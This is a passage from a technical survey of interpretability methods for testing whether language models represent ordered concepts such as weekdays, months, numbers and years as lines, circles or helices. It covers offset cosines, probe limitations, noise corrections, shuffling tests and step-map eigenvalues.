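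If there are several circles, each adds a term of the same form. With a period of 2, the items alternate between two values, so the turning part reverses at every step and contributes $a^2(-1)^j$. Hu and colleagues found this zigzag between odd and even numbers. The table includes a helix with such a component, half as large as the main circle's radius.

| Shape | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 | Lag 5 | Lag 10 |
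|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, equal or shrinking steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Line that bends by 9° per step | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Rippled line, similarity shrinking to 0.9 per step | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Helix with period 10 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 |
| The same helix with a period-2 component | 0.13 | 0.89 | −0.05 | 0.71 | −0.16 | 1 |

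The profile can't separate the two kinds of straight line, which differ only in the lengths of their steps. It separates the others if the sequence is long enough. The numbers from 1 to 5 on the first helix, for example, would look like a gently bending line.

Subtracting each number's vector from the next amplifies components with short periods, just as subtraction amplified the higher harmonics of the week, and shrinks those with long periods. It multiplies the variance by 4 for a period of 2, 1.38 for 5, 0.38 for 10 and 0.004 for 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the components of the helix roughly increase in size with their period. This order may well be reversed in the offsets for "one more", and a modest difference between odd and even numbers can dominate the cosines between those offsets.

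Steps of ten avoid this problem. The numbers 7 and 17 sit at the same place on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so the offset between them contains only the advance along the axis and any slow bend. The offsets for "ten more" can therefore be nearly parallel in a model where the offsets for "one more" point in very different directions.

Another way to isolate the turning is to subtract the mean offset from every offset before taking cosines. That mean depends only on the first and last items, so the sequence should cover a whole number of turns. The numbers from 0 to 90 cover a whole number of turns for periods of 2, 5 and 10, and stay below GPT-J's break at 100.

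### Four ordinal tasks

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value and counted the principal components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance among these averages. They did not measure offset cosines, but the counts limit the possible shapes, since a straight line needs only one component.

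| Quantity | Components needed | Best test score of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 in middle and late layers | 53–57% correct |
| Column of a table | 1 in middle and late layers | 98–100% correct |
| Indentation of Python code | Usually 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Row of a table | 1–4, depending on the model | 75–82% correct |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 4–5 | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 |

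Bassi and Tomar suggest that a quantity forms a line when the model can compute it from the current token, and a more complicated shape when the model has to combine information from several places. They call this tentative because they studied only four tasks.

A single dominant component doesn't guarantee an ordered line, however, because one outlier can produce it. In layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the average for bracket depth 0 has its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. Suppose depths 1 to 10 were all equally far from one another, with no order, and depth 0 were seven times as far from each of them. The first component would still hold about 90 per cent of the variance. But the offset from 0 to 1 would be long, and the other nine offsets between consecutive depths would be short and have no common direction.

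The result for orders of magnitude is also hard to reconcile with Cacioli's. On a straight logarithmic line, units, tens, hundreds and thousands would be roughly evenly spaced along one component. Bassi and Tomar needed four or five components and saw no clear progression. Their numbers came from web text, whereas Cacioli placed selected numbers in five fixed sentences, so differences in context could explain the conflict. Alternatively, the distances may be logarithmic but the line far from straight.

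### Why an accurate probe does not imply parallel offsets

Researchers often test for a number line or timeline by training a linear probe to predict an item's position. They report $R^2$, the share of the variance in position that the probe explains. A perfect probe has a weight vector $w$ with $w\cdot x_k=k+b$ for every item $k$ and some constant $b$. Subtracting this equation for consecutive items gives

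$$w\cdot d_k=1\quad\text{for every }k.$$

All the offsets therefore advance equally along $w$, but the equation does not constrain their other components. On a helix, the probe's $R^2$ is 1 however small the advance. If the helix with period 10 advances by a tenth of its radius per step, the mean cosine between offsets is only 0.03.

A linear probe can decode position fairly well even from a closed circle. For days numbered 1 to 7 on a flat, regular circle, the best linear probe has an $R^2$ of 0.66, and for the twelve months it has 0.63, although the mean cosine between the offsets is negative in both cases. Adding the second harmonic raises the $R^2$ for the days to 0.87, and adding the third raises it to 1. Proposition 4 of Karkada and colleagues shows more generally that the probe approximates a straight ramp by summing waves, with a squared error that shrinks at least as fast as one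 over the number of components. We should therefore expect a linear probe to decode years accurately from a rippled line.

High dimensions inflate $R^2$ further. Cacioli's probes reached an $R^2$ of 1.0 at every layer, because 4,096 weights can fit 26 values almost regardless of where they lie. Testing on held-out values exposes this overfitting but can still miss curvature, since a probe can interpolate along a smooth curve.

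A high $R^2$ also gives little information about individual steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, using 50 principal components, and obtained an $R^2$ of 0.997. The remaining 0.3 per cent of the variance corresponds to a typical error of 1.6, which is larger than the gap between consecutive numbers. When they tried to add numbers by adding positions on this line, fewer than 20 per cent of the answers below 100 were right.

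Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, nearly ran an offset test. They averaged activations for each year from 1990 to 2024 in five languages, defined a segment as the offset from one year to the next, and called the mean segment the path direction. They note that this direction is stable if most segments point the same way. But the mean equals the offset from 1990 to 2024 divided by 34, so it can be computed whether or not the segments point the same way. They then measured linearity by the $R^2$ of a probe rather than by the cosines between segments.

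Across models, this measure correlated with accuracy on questions about time at 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but at only 0.10 in Hausa. The correlation was generally strongest for years, and weaker and more mixed for months and days of the month. Bhatia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models represent months and days less robustly. Alternatively, $R^2$ may be the wrong measure for a cycle. A model that places the months on a perfect flat circle would score 0.63, lower than one that places them on a fairly noisy straight line.

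## Telling rotation from unordered sets, noise and plotting artefacts

Offsets often point in different directions even in relations without any cycle or curve. Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, measured the offsets of the BATS relations in 19 sets of word embeddings. The mean cosines were between 0.05 and 0.11, so a typical pair of offsets was nearly perpendicular. They still found a usable direction for the relations by fitting the flat boundary that best separates the first words of the pairs from the second words (countries from capitals, for instance) and taking the perpendicular to it. In all 19 sets, this direction predicted the second words better than the mean offset did.

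The method can't work for "next day" because every day is the first word of one pair and the second word of another, so there are no separate groups of first and second words. The low cosines look just like those of a cycle, but they aren't enough to show that there is one. The evidence has to come from their pattern, so a researcher needs to know which patterns unordered items and noisy measurements produce.

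### Unordered items and noisy ones

If the seven days have unrelated vectors, the cosine is −0.5 between consecutive offsets, which share a day, and 0 between all others. The lag profile is therefore −0.5, 0, 0, compared with 0.62, −0.22, −0.90 on a flat circle. It is exact for a simplex and holds on average for random points in many dimensions. (For random points in a plane the first value is about −0.41, and single cosines vary so much that seven days give only a rough estimate.)

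Noise pushes every other profile towards this one. The earlier formulas for a noisy straight line extend to any shape. If every true step has length $L$, each item's vector has an independent error with mean squared length $s^2$, and $\theta_\ell$ is the true angle between offsets $\ell$ steps apart, the expected cosines are roughly

$$\frac{L^2\cos\theta_1-s^2}{L^2+2s^2}\ \text{(lag 1)},\qquad \frac{L^2\cos\theta_\ell}{L^2+2s^2}\ \text{(lag 2 and beyond)}.$$

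The weekday activations in Llama-3.1-8B show how much this matters. Neighbouring days were 0.90 circle radii apart, while the scatter within a day was 0.65 radii across unrelated excerpts and 0.23 after matching the contexts. The table lists the resulting profiles alongside the turn of a regular circle. Its last column gives the cosine between two measurements of the same transition, each made with a separate set of prompts.

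| Arrangement of the seven days | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Same transition, measured twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat circle, no scatter | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 1 |
| Flat circle, scatter of 0.23 | 0.49 | −0.20 | −0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flat circle, scatter of 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.11 | −0.44 | 0.49 |
| Unordered set, no scatter | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing but noise | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a scatter of 0.65, the average cosine at lag 3 is −0.44, which still indicates a circle. Offsets on opposite sides of a circle point in nearly opposite directions, and neither noise nor an unordered set produces a clearly negative average at that lag. A test that compared only consecutive offsets would miss the circle, because their average cosine of 0.05 makes them look unrelated.

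The profile can't distinguish an unordered set from pure noise, since adding noise to unrelated vectors only gives more unrelated vectors. Measuring each transition twice does distinguish them. A model may well have a stable vector for every day but no order among the days, and then the two measurements agree.

### Cleaner measurements

Matching the contexts helps most in this example, raising the lag-1 cosine from 0.05 to 0.49. Another remedy is to use separate prompts for each item's two roles, so that the offset from Monday to Tuesday comes from one set of sentences and the offset from Tuesday to Wednesday from another. Tuesday's two errors are then independent, which removes the $-s^2$ that came from the shared error. The lag-1 cosine rises to 0.30 for the unmatched excerpts and 0.55 for the matched ones.

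The remaining effect is shrinkage by the factor $L^2/(L^2+2s^2)$, which is the cosine in the last column of the table. Dividing by this factor recovers the true value, since 0.305/0.489 and 0.551/0.884 both equal 0.62. This step, known in statistics as a correction for attenuation, becomes unreliable when the two measurements of a transition hardly agree, because the divisor is then close to zero.

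Averaging over prompts also helps. With a scatter of 0.65, averaging ten prompts for each day of the week brings the lag-1 cosine to 0.52, and averaging a hundred brings it to 0.61. But averaging can't remove an error that all the prompts share, such as the verb "may" affecting the representation of the month.

Distances are a useful check on the cosines, especially for cycles with strong higher harmonics. Independent noise adds the same amount, $2s^2$, to the squared distance between any two different items, so the nearest pairs stay nearest on average. The example week with harmonics of 60, 25 and 15 per cent has a profile of −0.23, −0.18, −0.09 in the full space, which could be mistaken for an unordered set with some noise. But days three steps apart in that week are 1.32 times as far apart as neighbours, whereas the ratio in an unordered set would be 1.

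### Long offsets look more consistent than short ones

The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between relations. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, studied NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, in 135 languages. For a pair of concepts such as man and woman, he computed the offset in each language, then averaged the cosines between these offsets and their mean. This is a transition test with languages as the contexts.

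The score averaged 0.84 across 22 pairs, but this is not strong evidence that the model encodes these relations. Seven of the pairs were deliberately unrelated, such as tree and red or stone and sleep, and they averaged 0.86, while closely related pairs such as I and we averaged 0.82. The score mostly tracked the distance between the two concepts' centroids, with a correlation of 0.84.

Mathewson derives the reason. If the centroids are a distance $D$ apart and the language-specific parts of the offset have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score is about

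$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

Any two distant concepts therefore have consistent offsets, even if they are unrelated. The bias would also affect a comparison between "one day later" and "three days later". Days three steps apart on the circle are separated by 1.95 radii. With a scatter of 0.65, the formula gives about 0.7 for a one-day transition and 0.9 for a three-day one, although the model places the days equally well in both cases.

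To correct for distance, he fitted the trend across all the pairs and compared the residuals. Related pairs averaged 0.012 above the trend and unrelated pairs 0.025 below it, a tiny but statistically clear difference. He separated them more cleanly by subtracting the centroids and language averages, then measuring whether the two words' remaining deviations pointed the same way. The mean cosine between these deviations was 0.17 for related pairs and zero for unrelated ones, and every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. A simpler precaution is to compare each transition only with control pairs that are equally far apart.

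### Shuffling the order

A shuffling test checks whether the calendar order fits the vectors better than other orders do. A researcher computes a statistic for the calendar order and for every other order. The p-value is the share of orders that fit at least as well as the calendar order.

The test statistic has to depend on the order of the items. On a complete cycle, the leave-one-out score doesn't depend on order, and the mean pairwise cosine barely does. The cosine between consecutive offsets and the length of the closed tour through the points are both suitable. A measure of how well a constant turn fits is less suitable, because on a flat, regular circle, visiting every second or every third day of the week also gives a constant turn, so the calendar order would tie with two others.

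A cycle of $n$ items has $(n-1)!/2$ distinct orders, because neither the starting point nor the direction of travel matters. Seven days have 360, so the p-value from a shuffling test can't fall below 1/360, or 0.0028. This is low enough for a single test at the usual threshold of 0.05. But if a researcher tests every layer and divides the threshold by the number of layers, no result for the days can pass once there are more than 18 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Averaging the statistic over layers first and running a single shuffling test avoids the problem. Twelve months have about 20 million orders, so the limit doesn't matter for them. Four seasons have only three, so the p-value can't fall below 1/3 and a shuffling test can't provide useful evidence about their order.

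A low p-value in a shuffling test rejects only the idea that the labels are interchangeable, so it establishes their order but not their shape. A straight line or a horseshoe would pass as easily as a circle, since their neighbours are also close together. Lee and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for statistical tests of linear representation in general. One has to assume what the vectors would look like without a linear representation, and rejecting that one alternative doesn't establish that the representation is linear.

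### Separability and mixture

The two statistical indices that placed the day, month and year groups in GPT-2 near the top of the ranking test for a different alternative, that a two-dimensional pattern is really two simpler features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* calls a feature reducible if some rotation of its axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together.

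The separability index measures independence. For a cloud of points in a plane, it is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations of the axes:

$$S=\min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b).$$

Mutual information is zero when one coordinate carries no information about the other. A normally distributed cloud can always be rotated so that this is the case, so its index is zero. On a ring the index stays high for every rotation, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. A high separability index therefore rules out Gaussian noise, and it rules out pairs of independent quantities. (The paper's example of such a pair is latitude and longitude.)

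The mixture index measures how many points fit into a narrow band around a line:

$$M_\varepsilon=\max_{v,\,c}\;P\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(v\cdot f+c)^2\big]}\Big),$$

where $f$ is a point in the cloud and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. A high value suggests that the second dimension is idle most of the time. This is how a simplex would behave in which each item has its own axis, as breeds of dog might. Six of its seven corners have the same coordinate along the seventh axis, so in the full space the index would be 6/7, or 0.86. A line can pass through at most two corners of a regular heptagon, which gives 0.29 if the days form tight clusters.

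The researchers applied both indices to two-dimensional projections, which considerably weakens the second. The seven corners of a simplex can form a perfect ring when projected onto the right plane, and their index would then also be 0.29. Neither index uses the labels, so a ring of days in scrambled order would score the same as one in calendar order.

The ranking also depends on how one combines the two indices. Multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index put the days 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th among the 1,000 groups. Ranking the groups by each index separately and taking the better of the two positions moved the months to 105th. The indices work well for narrowing down a thousand candidates, which was their purpose, but much less well for deciding what shape a candidate has.

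### Comparing candidate shapes

One can also specify several shapes in advance and see which fits best. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, a later version of *Shape Happens*, turned this into a general procedure. Each candidate shape is a rule for how far apart two labels should be. For a circle, with dates scaled to run from 0 to 1, the ideal distance is the chord

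$$d(y_i,y_j)=2\sin\!\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big),\qquad \delta=|y_i-y_j|,$$

and for separate clusters it is 0 within a label and 1 between labels. Multidimensional scaling, which reconstructs positions from a table of distances, converts these into ideal coordinates in three dimensions. A linear regression then maps the activations onto the coordinates. Finally, the researchers measure the remaining error on held-out prompts:

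$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i-Wx_j\rVert-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

They call $S$ the stress and report $-\log S$, so a higher score means a better fit.

Their prompts mention three people, each with a date or another expression of time, and end with a question such as who took a bus first. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt. Across 500 resamplings of the data, a circle fitted the dates best in all seven models they compared, a logarithmic line fitted durations, and separate clusters fitted the seasons. The scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are typical:

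| Candidate shape | Dates | Durations | Seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 1.87 | 6.31 |
| Logarithmic line | 1.23 | 2.94 | 6.23 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 2.10 | 6.55 |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 1.96 | 2.35 | 6.43 |
| Circle | 2.27 | 1.87 | 6.52 |
| Circle with distances along the arc | 2.21 | 1.73 | 2.92 |
| Separate clusters | 0.46 | 1.16 | 6.85 |

For durations, one shape clearly fits best, although Tiblias and colleagues note that the durations in their prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically. For dates, the circle scores only slightly better than the semicircle. The small gap is surprising, because 31 December is next to 1 January on a circle but a full diameter away on a semicircle. It probably arises because the regression can stretch and combine the harmonics of a loop, just as a linear probe can read a straight timeline from one. A good score shows that a linear map can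 extract a shape from the activations, but the activations themselves may have a different shape.

The statistical tests don't clearly separate the best shapes. In ordinary cross-validation, the winning shape usually performed about as well as the next one to three. Every gap became significant only with 500 resamplings (except in one task with two labels), but resampling adds no data, and with enough repetitions almost any difference becomes significant.

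When a concept has few labels, many shapes can fit it well. For seasons, all the shapes but one fit almost perfectly, because a linear map can send four independent clusters to any four points in three dimensions. In the task with two labels (warm and cold months), six shapes had exactly the same score. The paper notes the problem for two labels, but it applies to every short list. If the centroids of the seven days formed a simplex, which has no order, a linear map could still arrange them on a perfect circle in calendar order or any other order. Testing on new sentences wouldn't reveal this, because they would contain the same seven days.

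Fitting the map on six days of the week and using it to place the seventh would distinguish a circle from a simplex, in which all seven days are equally far apart. If the days lie on a flat circle, the seventh lands in its proper place. If they form a simplex, it lands near the centre, a sixth of a radius away on the side opposite its proper place. The comparison between clusters and other shapes also needs six dimensions rather than the three the method used, because seven equally distant points don't fit in fewer.

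As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels and refitted the best-fitting shape. The score for dates dropped by 0.93 to 2.08 in the three models they tested, to between 0.81 and 1.00. This is convincing because the map has to fit 365 dates and can't place each one separately. For the time of day, a circle was again the best of the seven candidates in Llama and Qwen, but all seven fit poorly and the circle beat its shuffled control by only 0.22 and 0.07, so its ranking isn't evidence of a circular shape. The circle was much clearer at the token for the time itself. Shuffling labels among prompts also destroys the clusters along with their order, so for a short list of items the control can't show that the order matters.

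### Arcs and waves from principal components

An unsupervised plot avoids the risk of fitting a shape to the labels, but it tends to show ordered data as a horseshoe, a bias statisticians have known about since the 1970s. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) explains why this happens, using the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives, which formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

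In their model the politicians of a party stand evenly spaced along a straight line from left to right. The votes give a good measure of distance for similar politicians and a poor one for dissimilar ones, so the analysis uses $1-e^{-|x-y|}$ in place of the distance $|x-y|$. This levels off, and politicians at opposite ends seem hardly farther apart than those at moderate distances. With exact distances, multidimensional scaling would return the straight line. With these, the two leading components are approximately

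$$\sin\!\big(3.67\,(x-\tfrac12)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\big(6.39\,(x-\tfrac12)\big),$$

and plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. These are the same waves that the co-occurrence theory predicts for years and other open sequences, for the case where similarity decays over the whole length of the sequence.

When the data are activations, however, a horseshoe reflects a real bend. Principal components preserve the real distances between vectors, so a sequence that was straight in the model would plot as straight. It would still be a mistake to treat the second component as a separate property, such as "being near the middle", because it follows automatically from similarity levelling off with distance.

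A horseshoe can also nearly close. In the case above, the distance between its ends is 97 per cent of the distance between its widest points. If similarity instead decays over a twentieth of the sequence, the same equations give only about 28 per cent, and the plot looks like a ring with a small gap. This may explain why the years of the twentieth century appeared as a circle in GPT-2, alongside the days and months, although 1999 doesn't lead back to 1900. Tiblias and colleagues describe the shape of the years as a U.

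The remedy is to measure the step from the last item back to the first in the full space. On a true cycle, this closing step is about as long as any other. For the years of a century, if similarity decays over five years, it would be 2.3 times as long as the other steps.

Even random sequences give smooth plots. Suppose each item is the previous one plus a random step, in so many dimensions that all the steps are perpendicular, so the cosine between any two neighbour-to-neighbour offsets is zero. The principal components are still regular waves. The first completes half a turn over the sequence and the second a full turn. Together they account for 76 per cent of the variance in a long sequence, and plotting one against the other gives a parabola.

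Neuroscientists meet the same problem in recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's work on wave-like components in data that contain no oscillation, and warn that the intuitive reading of such plots often misleads. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains that if many neurons follow the same bell-shaped signal with slightly different delays, the analysis finds extra components that resemble the signal's successive derivatives. These components look like additional signals but are only a by-product of the delays.

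Closed sequences have their own version. Take seven items joined by random steps that have to lead back to the start, and are otherwise as unrelated as possible. The two leading components show a regular heptagon in the right order. The share of variance in this plane helps to judge such a picture:

| Arrangement | Share of the leading plane, 7 days | Share of the leading plane, 12 months | Lag profile for days |
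|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered set | 33% | 18% | −0.50, 0, 0 |
| Random steps that return to the start | 66% | 63% | −0.17, −0.17, −0.17 |
| Flat circle | 100% | 100% | 0.62, −0.22, −0.90 |

A ring of days that holds a third of the variance could come from an unordered set, especially if the researcher used the labels to choose the plane. A ring that holds two thirds is good evidence of order, but it requires only that neighbouring days be more alike than distant ones. For the offsets to turn visibly in the full space, the ring must hold even more of the variance, about 78 per cent in the earlier example.

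## Classifying the structure by the map from one step to the next

A lag profile lists the angles between offsets. One can also look for the rule that turns each offset into the next. On a straight line with equal steps, the rule is to keep the same vector. On a circle, it is to turn the vector through a fixed angle. Both rules are linear maps, so a researcher can estimate the matrix $A$ that comes closest to satisfying

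$$d_{k+1}=A\,d_k\quad\text{for every }k$$

and read the structure off it. This matrix is the step map.

### Reading the eigenvalues

The method comes from fluid dynamics, where it is called dynamic mode decomposition. Engineers take snapshots of a flow, fit the matrix that best maps each snapshot to the next, and compute the matrix's eigenvalues. *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Tu, Rowley and colleagues, 2013) defines the method for any list of input and output vectors, even if they don't form a time series, so it also applies to consecutive offsets.

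An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies some vector. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which the matrix turns vectors. The pair's modulus (distance from zero) gives the growth or decay per step, and its angle gives the turn per step.

| Arrangement | How each offset follows from the last | Eigenvalues of the step map |
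|---|---|---|
| Translation | Unchanged | 1 |
| Parallel steps that shrink by a fixed ratio $q$ | Multiplied by $q$ | $q$, between 0 and 1 |
| Rotation through $\theta$ | Turned through $\theta$ | $\cos\theta\pm i\sin\theta$, with modulus 1 |
| Helix | The advance stays and the rest turns | 1 and a pair with modulus 1 |
| Alternation | Reversed | −1 |

A structure that combines several parts has the eigenvalues of all of them. For example, a line of numbers with a gap between odd and even has eigenvalues 1 and −1. A week with three harmonics has pairs of eigenvalues at angles of 51.4, 102.9 and 154.3 degrees.

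A logarithmic number line fits the second row only loosely, because its steps don't shrink by a fixed ratio. From 1 to 9, each step is between 0.58 and 0.88 times as long as the one before, and the best single factor is 0.67. If the items are 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, the steps are equal and the eigenvalue is 1.

The step map $A$ of a closed cycle cannot have the eigenvalue 1. Suppose that $A$ maps every offset exactly to the next, all the way round. Applying $I+A+\dots+A^{n-1}$ to any offset then adds up all the offsets in the cycle, which gives zero. The same sum maps any vector $v$ with $Av=v$ to $nv$, so $v$ must be zero. This restates Dai's theorem in terms of the step map.

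One can also fit the map to the items themselves, as $x_{k+1}=A\,x_k+b$. Subtracting consecutive equations removes $b$ and leaves the rule for offsets, so an exact fit has the same $A$ for items and offsets. Hirsh, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Centering Data Improves the Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, prove that including $b$ is equivalent to subtracting the means of the inputs and outputs before fitting. Fitting $b$ also lets one find the centre of a rotation, the point $c$ with $c=Ac+b$. Translations and helices have no such point.

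With noisy data, fitting the map to the items works better than fitting it to the offsets. Independent errors in the items shrink the eigenvalues but don't change their angles, whereas the error shared by consecutive offsets changes both. For the days in Llama-3.1-8B with a scatter of 0.65 radii, a fit to the items in the plane of the circle should give a pair of eigenvalues with modulus 0.70 at 51 degrees, while a fit to the offsets would give 0.37 at 85 degrees. A modulus below 1 is therefore weak evidence that the steps shrink, and the step lengths are better evidence.

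### Earlier models of relations as rotations

Knowledge-graph methods such as RotatE train their vectors so that relations become rotations. Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, looked for rotations in word vectors that were not trained this way. The paper represented word relations by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. On 14 types of analogy with GloVe vectors, the orthogonal maps found the right word 76.1% of the time on average, compared with 78.2% for adding the mean offset and 79.8% for unrestricted linear maps.

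These maps can't show that the relations are rotations, because Ethayarajh fitted them to imitate translations. He took 2,000 random words, added the relation's mean offset $b$ to each vector $x$, and looked for the orthogonal matrix that best carried the original vectors to the shifted ones. He avoided fitting the real word pairs because there are far fewer pairs than dimensions, which invites overfitting. The best orthogonal matrix depends only on

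$$\sum_x (x+b)\,x^\top=\sum_x x\,x^\top+b\Big(\sum_x x\Big)^{\!\top}.$$

If the word vectors averaged to zero, the second term would vanish and the best matrix would be the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The method can approximate a translation only because the mean word vector is not zero. For "next day", the mean offset is zero, so the method would return the identity even if the days formed a perfect circle.

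Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, studied negation, conditionality and politeness in whole sentences across seven languages. GPT-4.5 wrote 1,000 sentence pairs for each combination of language and change. The three embedding models they used place sentences on a sphere. For each pair, their method rotates the original sentence to a fixed reference point, applies the same rotation to the changed sentence, and records the direction and length of the arc between the two. It then averages these arcs. To predict the embedding of a new sentence's negation, it rotates the average arc back so that it starts at that sentence, and takes the arc's endpoint as the prediction. The mean cosine between predicted and actual embeddings was 0.79 for negation, 0.78 for conditionality and 0.76 for politeness.

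Any two points on a sphere are joined by some rotation, so rotating one sentence to another is no discovery in itself. The real claim is that the arcs agree once the sentences have been lined up, which makes this a test for a shared offset on a curved surface. Freenor and Alvarez compared it with a simpler average of the differences that also respects the sphere, and with a single rotation for all sentences:

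| Method | Grammatical pairs (BLiMP) | Pairs related in meaning (SICK) | Transfer between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average arc after alignment | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Average difference on the sphere | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| One rotation for all sentences | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

The single rotation is the closest to a step map, and it did worst outside the grammatical pairs. Freenor and Alvarez conclude that methods designed for the sphere do better than linear ones. But a rotation about the sphere's centre also keeps every point on the sphere, so leaving the sphere can't be why the single rotation failed. Overfitting is a likelier reason, because a rotation in the 3,072 dimensions of their largest model has about 4.7 million free parameters, which 1,000 pairs can't determine.

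### A step map for numbers

The closest published example of a step map for an ordered concept is in an appendix of *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond the Readout* studied additions and subtractions in Gemma4-12B, presented as text or as images. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, it found 22 directions in layer 43 in which swapping one number's coordinates for another's usually changes the model's answer accordingly.

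They averaged the activations for each result, brought the four sets of averages into common coordinates, and fitted one orthogonal matrix that maps each number to its successor. They fitted the matrix only on text additions and held out some numbers for testing. When they applied it to the held-out numbers, the nearest average was the correct successor's in 66.7% of cases for text addition and in 65.0 to 70.0% for the other three combinations. The identity and random orthogonal matrices scored close to zero. Overfitting can't explain the result, because the matrix works on numbers and combinations it wasn't fitted to.

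The matrix has limits as a model of "one more". Accuracy fell when Juan and colleagues applied it repeatedly, and the model wrote out the successor in full in only 9.5% of cases after the intervention. They therefore call the matrix a local regularity and don't claim that the model adds by applying it. Some of the decline may come from their using an orthogonal matrix with no constant term. Such a matrix leaves each point's distance from the origin unchanged, so it can approximate a few steps along a line or a helix but can't follow one that keeps advancing.

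The same paper illustrates an advantage of eigenvalues over offset directions. Directions learned from text or images retained only 53% of their effect when the same operation was presented in the other format. After a single rotation and rescaling, they retained 91%. The offset from 52 to 53 can thus point in different directions for text and images even though the numbers are arranged in much the same way. Cosines between the text and image offsets would be low, but rotating and rescaling the whole arrangement doesn't change the eigenvalues of its step map.

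### Angles depend on the inner product

Stretching an arrangement changes its cosines. Put the twelve months on a regular circle and stretch the circle by a factor of three along the line from January to July. Consecutive offsets used to have a cosine of 0.87 everywhere. Now the cosines run from 0.21, where the path bends sharply at the ends of the ellipse, to 0.98 along its flat sides. The step map changes from

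$$\begin{pmatrix}0.87&-0.50\\0.50&0.87\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.87&-1.50\\0.17&0.87\end{pmatrix},$$

and both matrices have the eigenvalues $0.87\pm0.50i$, a turn of 30 degrees. In general, if an invertible matrix $H$ changes the coordinates, $A$ becomes $HAH^{-1}$, which always has the same eigenvalues as $A$.

Stretching changes the averaged lag profile only modestly, from 0.87, 0.50 and 0 at one, two and three steps to 0.80, 0.42 and 0. It affects an orthogonal fit more. The orthogonal matrix that best maps each stretched offset to the next turns by only 19 degrees, so a researcher who assumes a pure rotation would underestimate the angle by about a third. An unrestricted linear fit recovers the full 30 degrees.

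A ratio of three is small compared with the stretching in the causal inner product. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, computed a closely related matrix for 17 models. Among the models they list, its largest eigenvalue is 2,600 to 284,000 times its smallest. Whitening uses the square root, so it stretches some directions 50 to 530 times as much as others. A circle's plane is unlikely to contain both the most and the least stretched directions, but whitening could still change cosines a lot. Activations also need the opposite stretch from unembeddings to keep the model's predictions the same.

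Acharya and colleagues also tested whether the causal inner product helps transfer concept directions from one language to another. It beat ordinary alignment in 50.3% of comparisons, while a control with the same eigenvalues but random directions did so in 51.0%. This is only one application, but the result gives no reason to regard the whitened angles as the true ones.

Whitening can create a pattern by itself. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows that it makes vectors exactly orthogonal when there are at least as many dimensions as vectors. Its examples include made-up categories of random objects, which form simplices just as animal categories do, and an untrained unembedding matrix with the same geometry as a trained one. Whitening the centroids of the seven days with their own covariance turns them into a regular simplex if they are in general position, so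 the lag profile is −0.50, 0, 0 whatever the model has learned. Whitening with the covariance of the whole vocabulary has a weaker effect, because there are many more words than dimensions.

Yao and colleagues classify common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling all preserve cosines, and all of these except rescaling preserve distances. Any invertible linear change preserves the rank of a set of vectors and the subspace they span. It also preserves the eigenvalues of the step map and, because parallel offsets stay parallel, cosines of exactly 1 or −1.

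But Yao and colleagues also stress that the analysis as a whole must be unaffected by stretching the space. Researchers usually reduce the data to a few principal components before fitting a step map. Stretching can change which components come first, so the eigenvalues can change too. A good precaution is to run the analysis with and without whitening by the vocabulary's covariance and check whether the angle stays the same.

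### Why a perfect fit can be worthless

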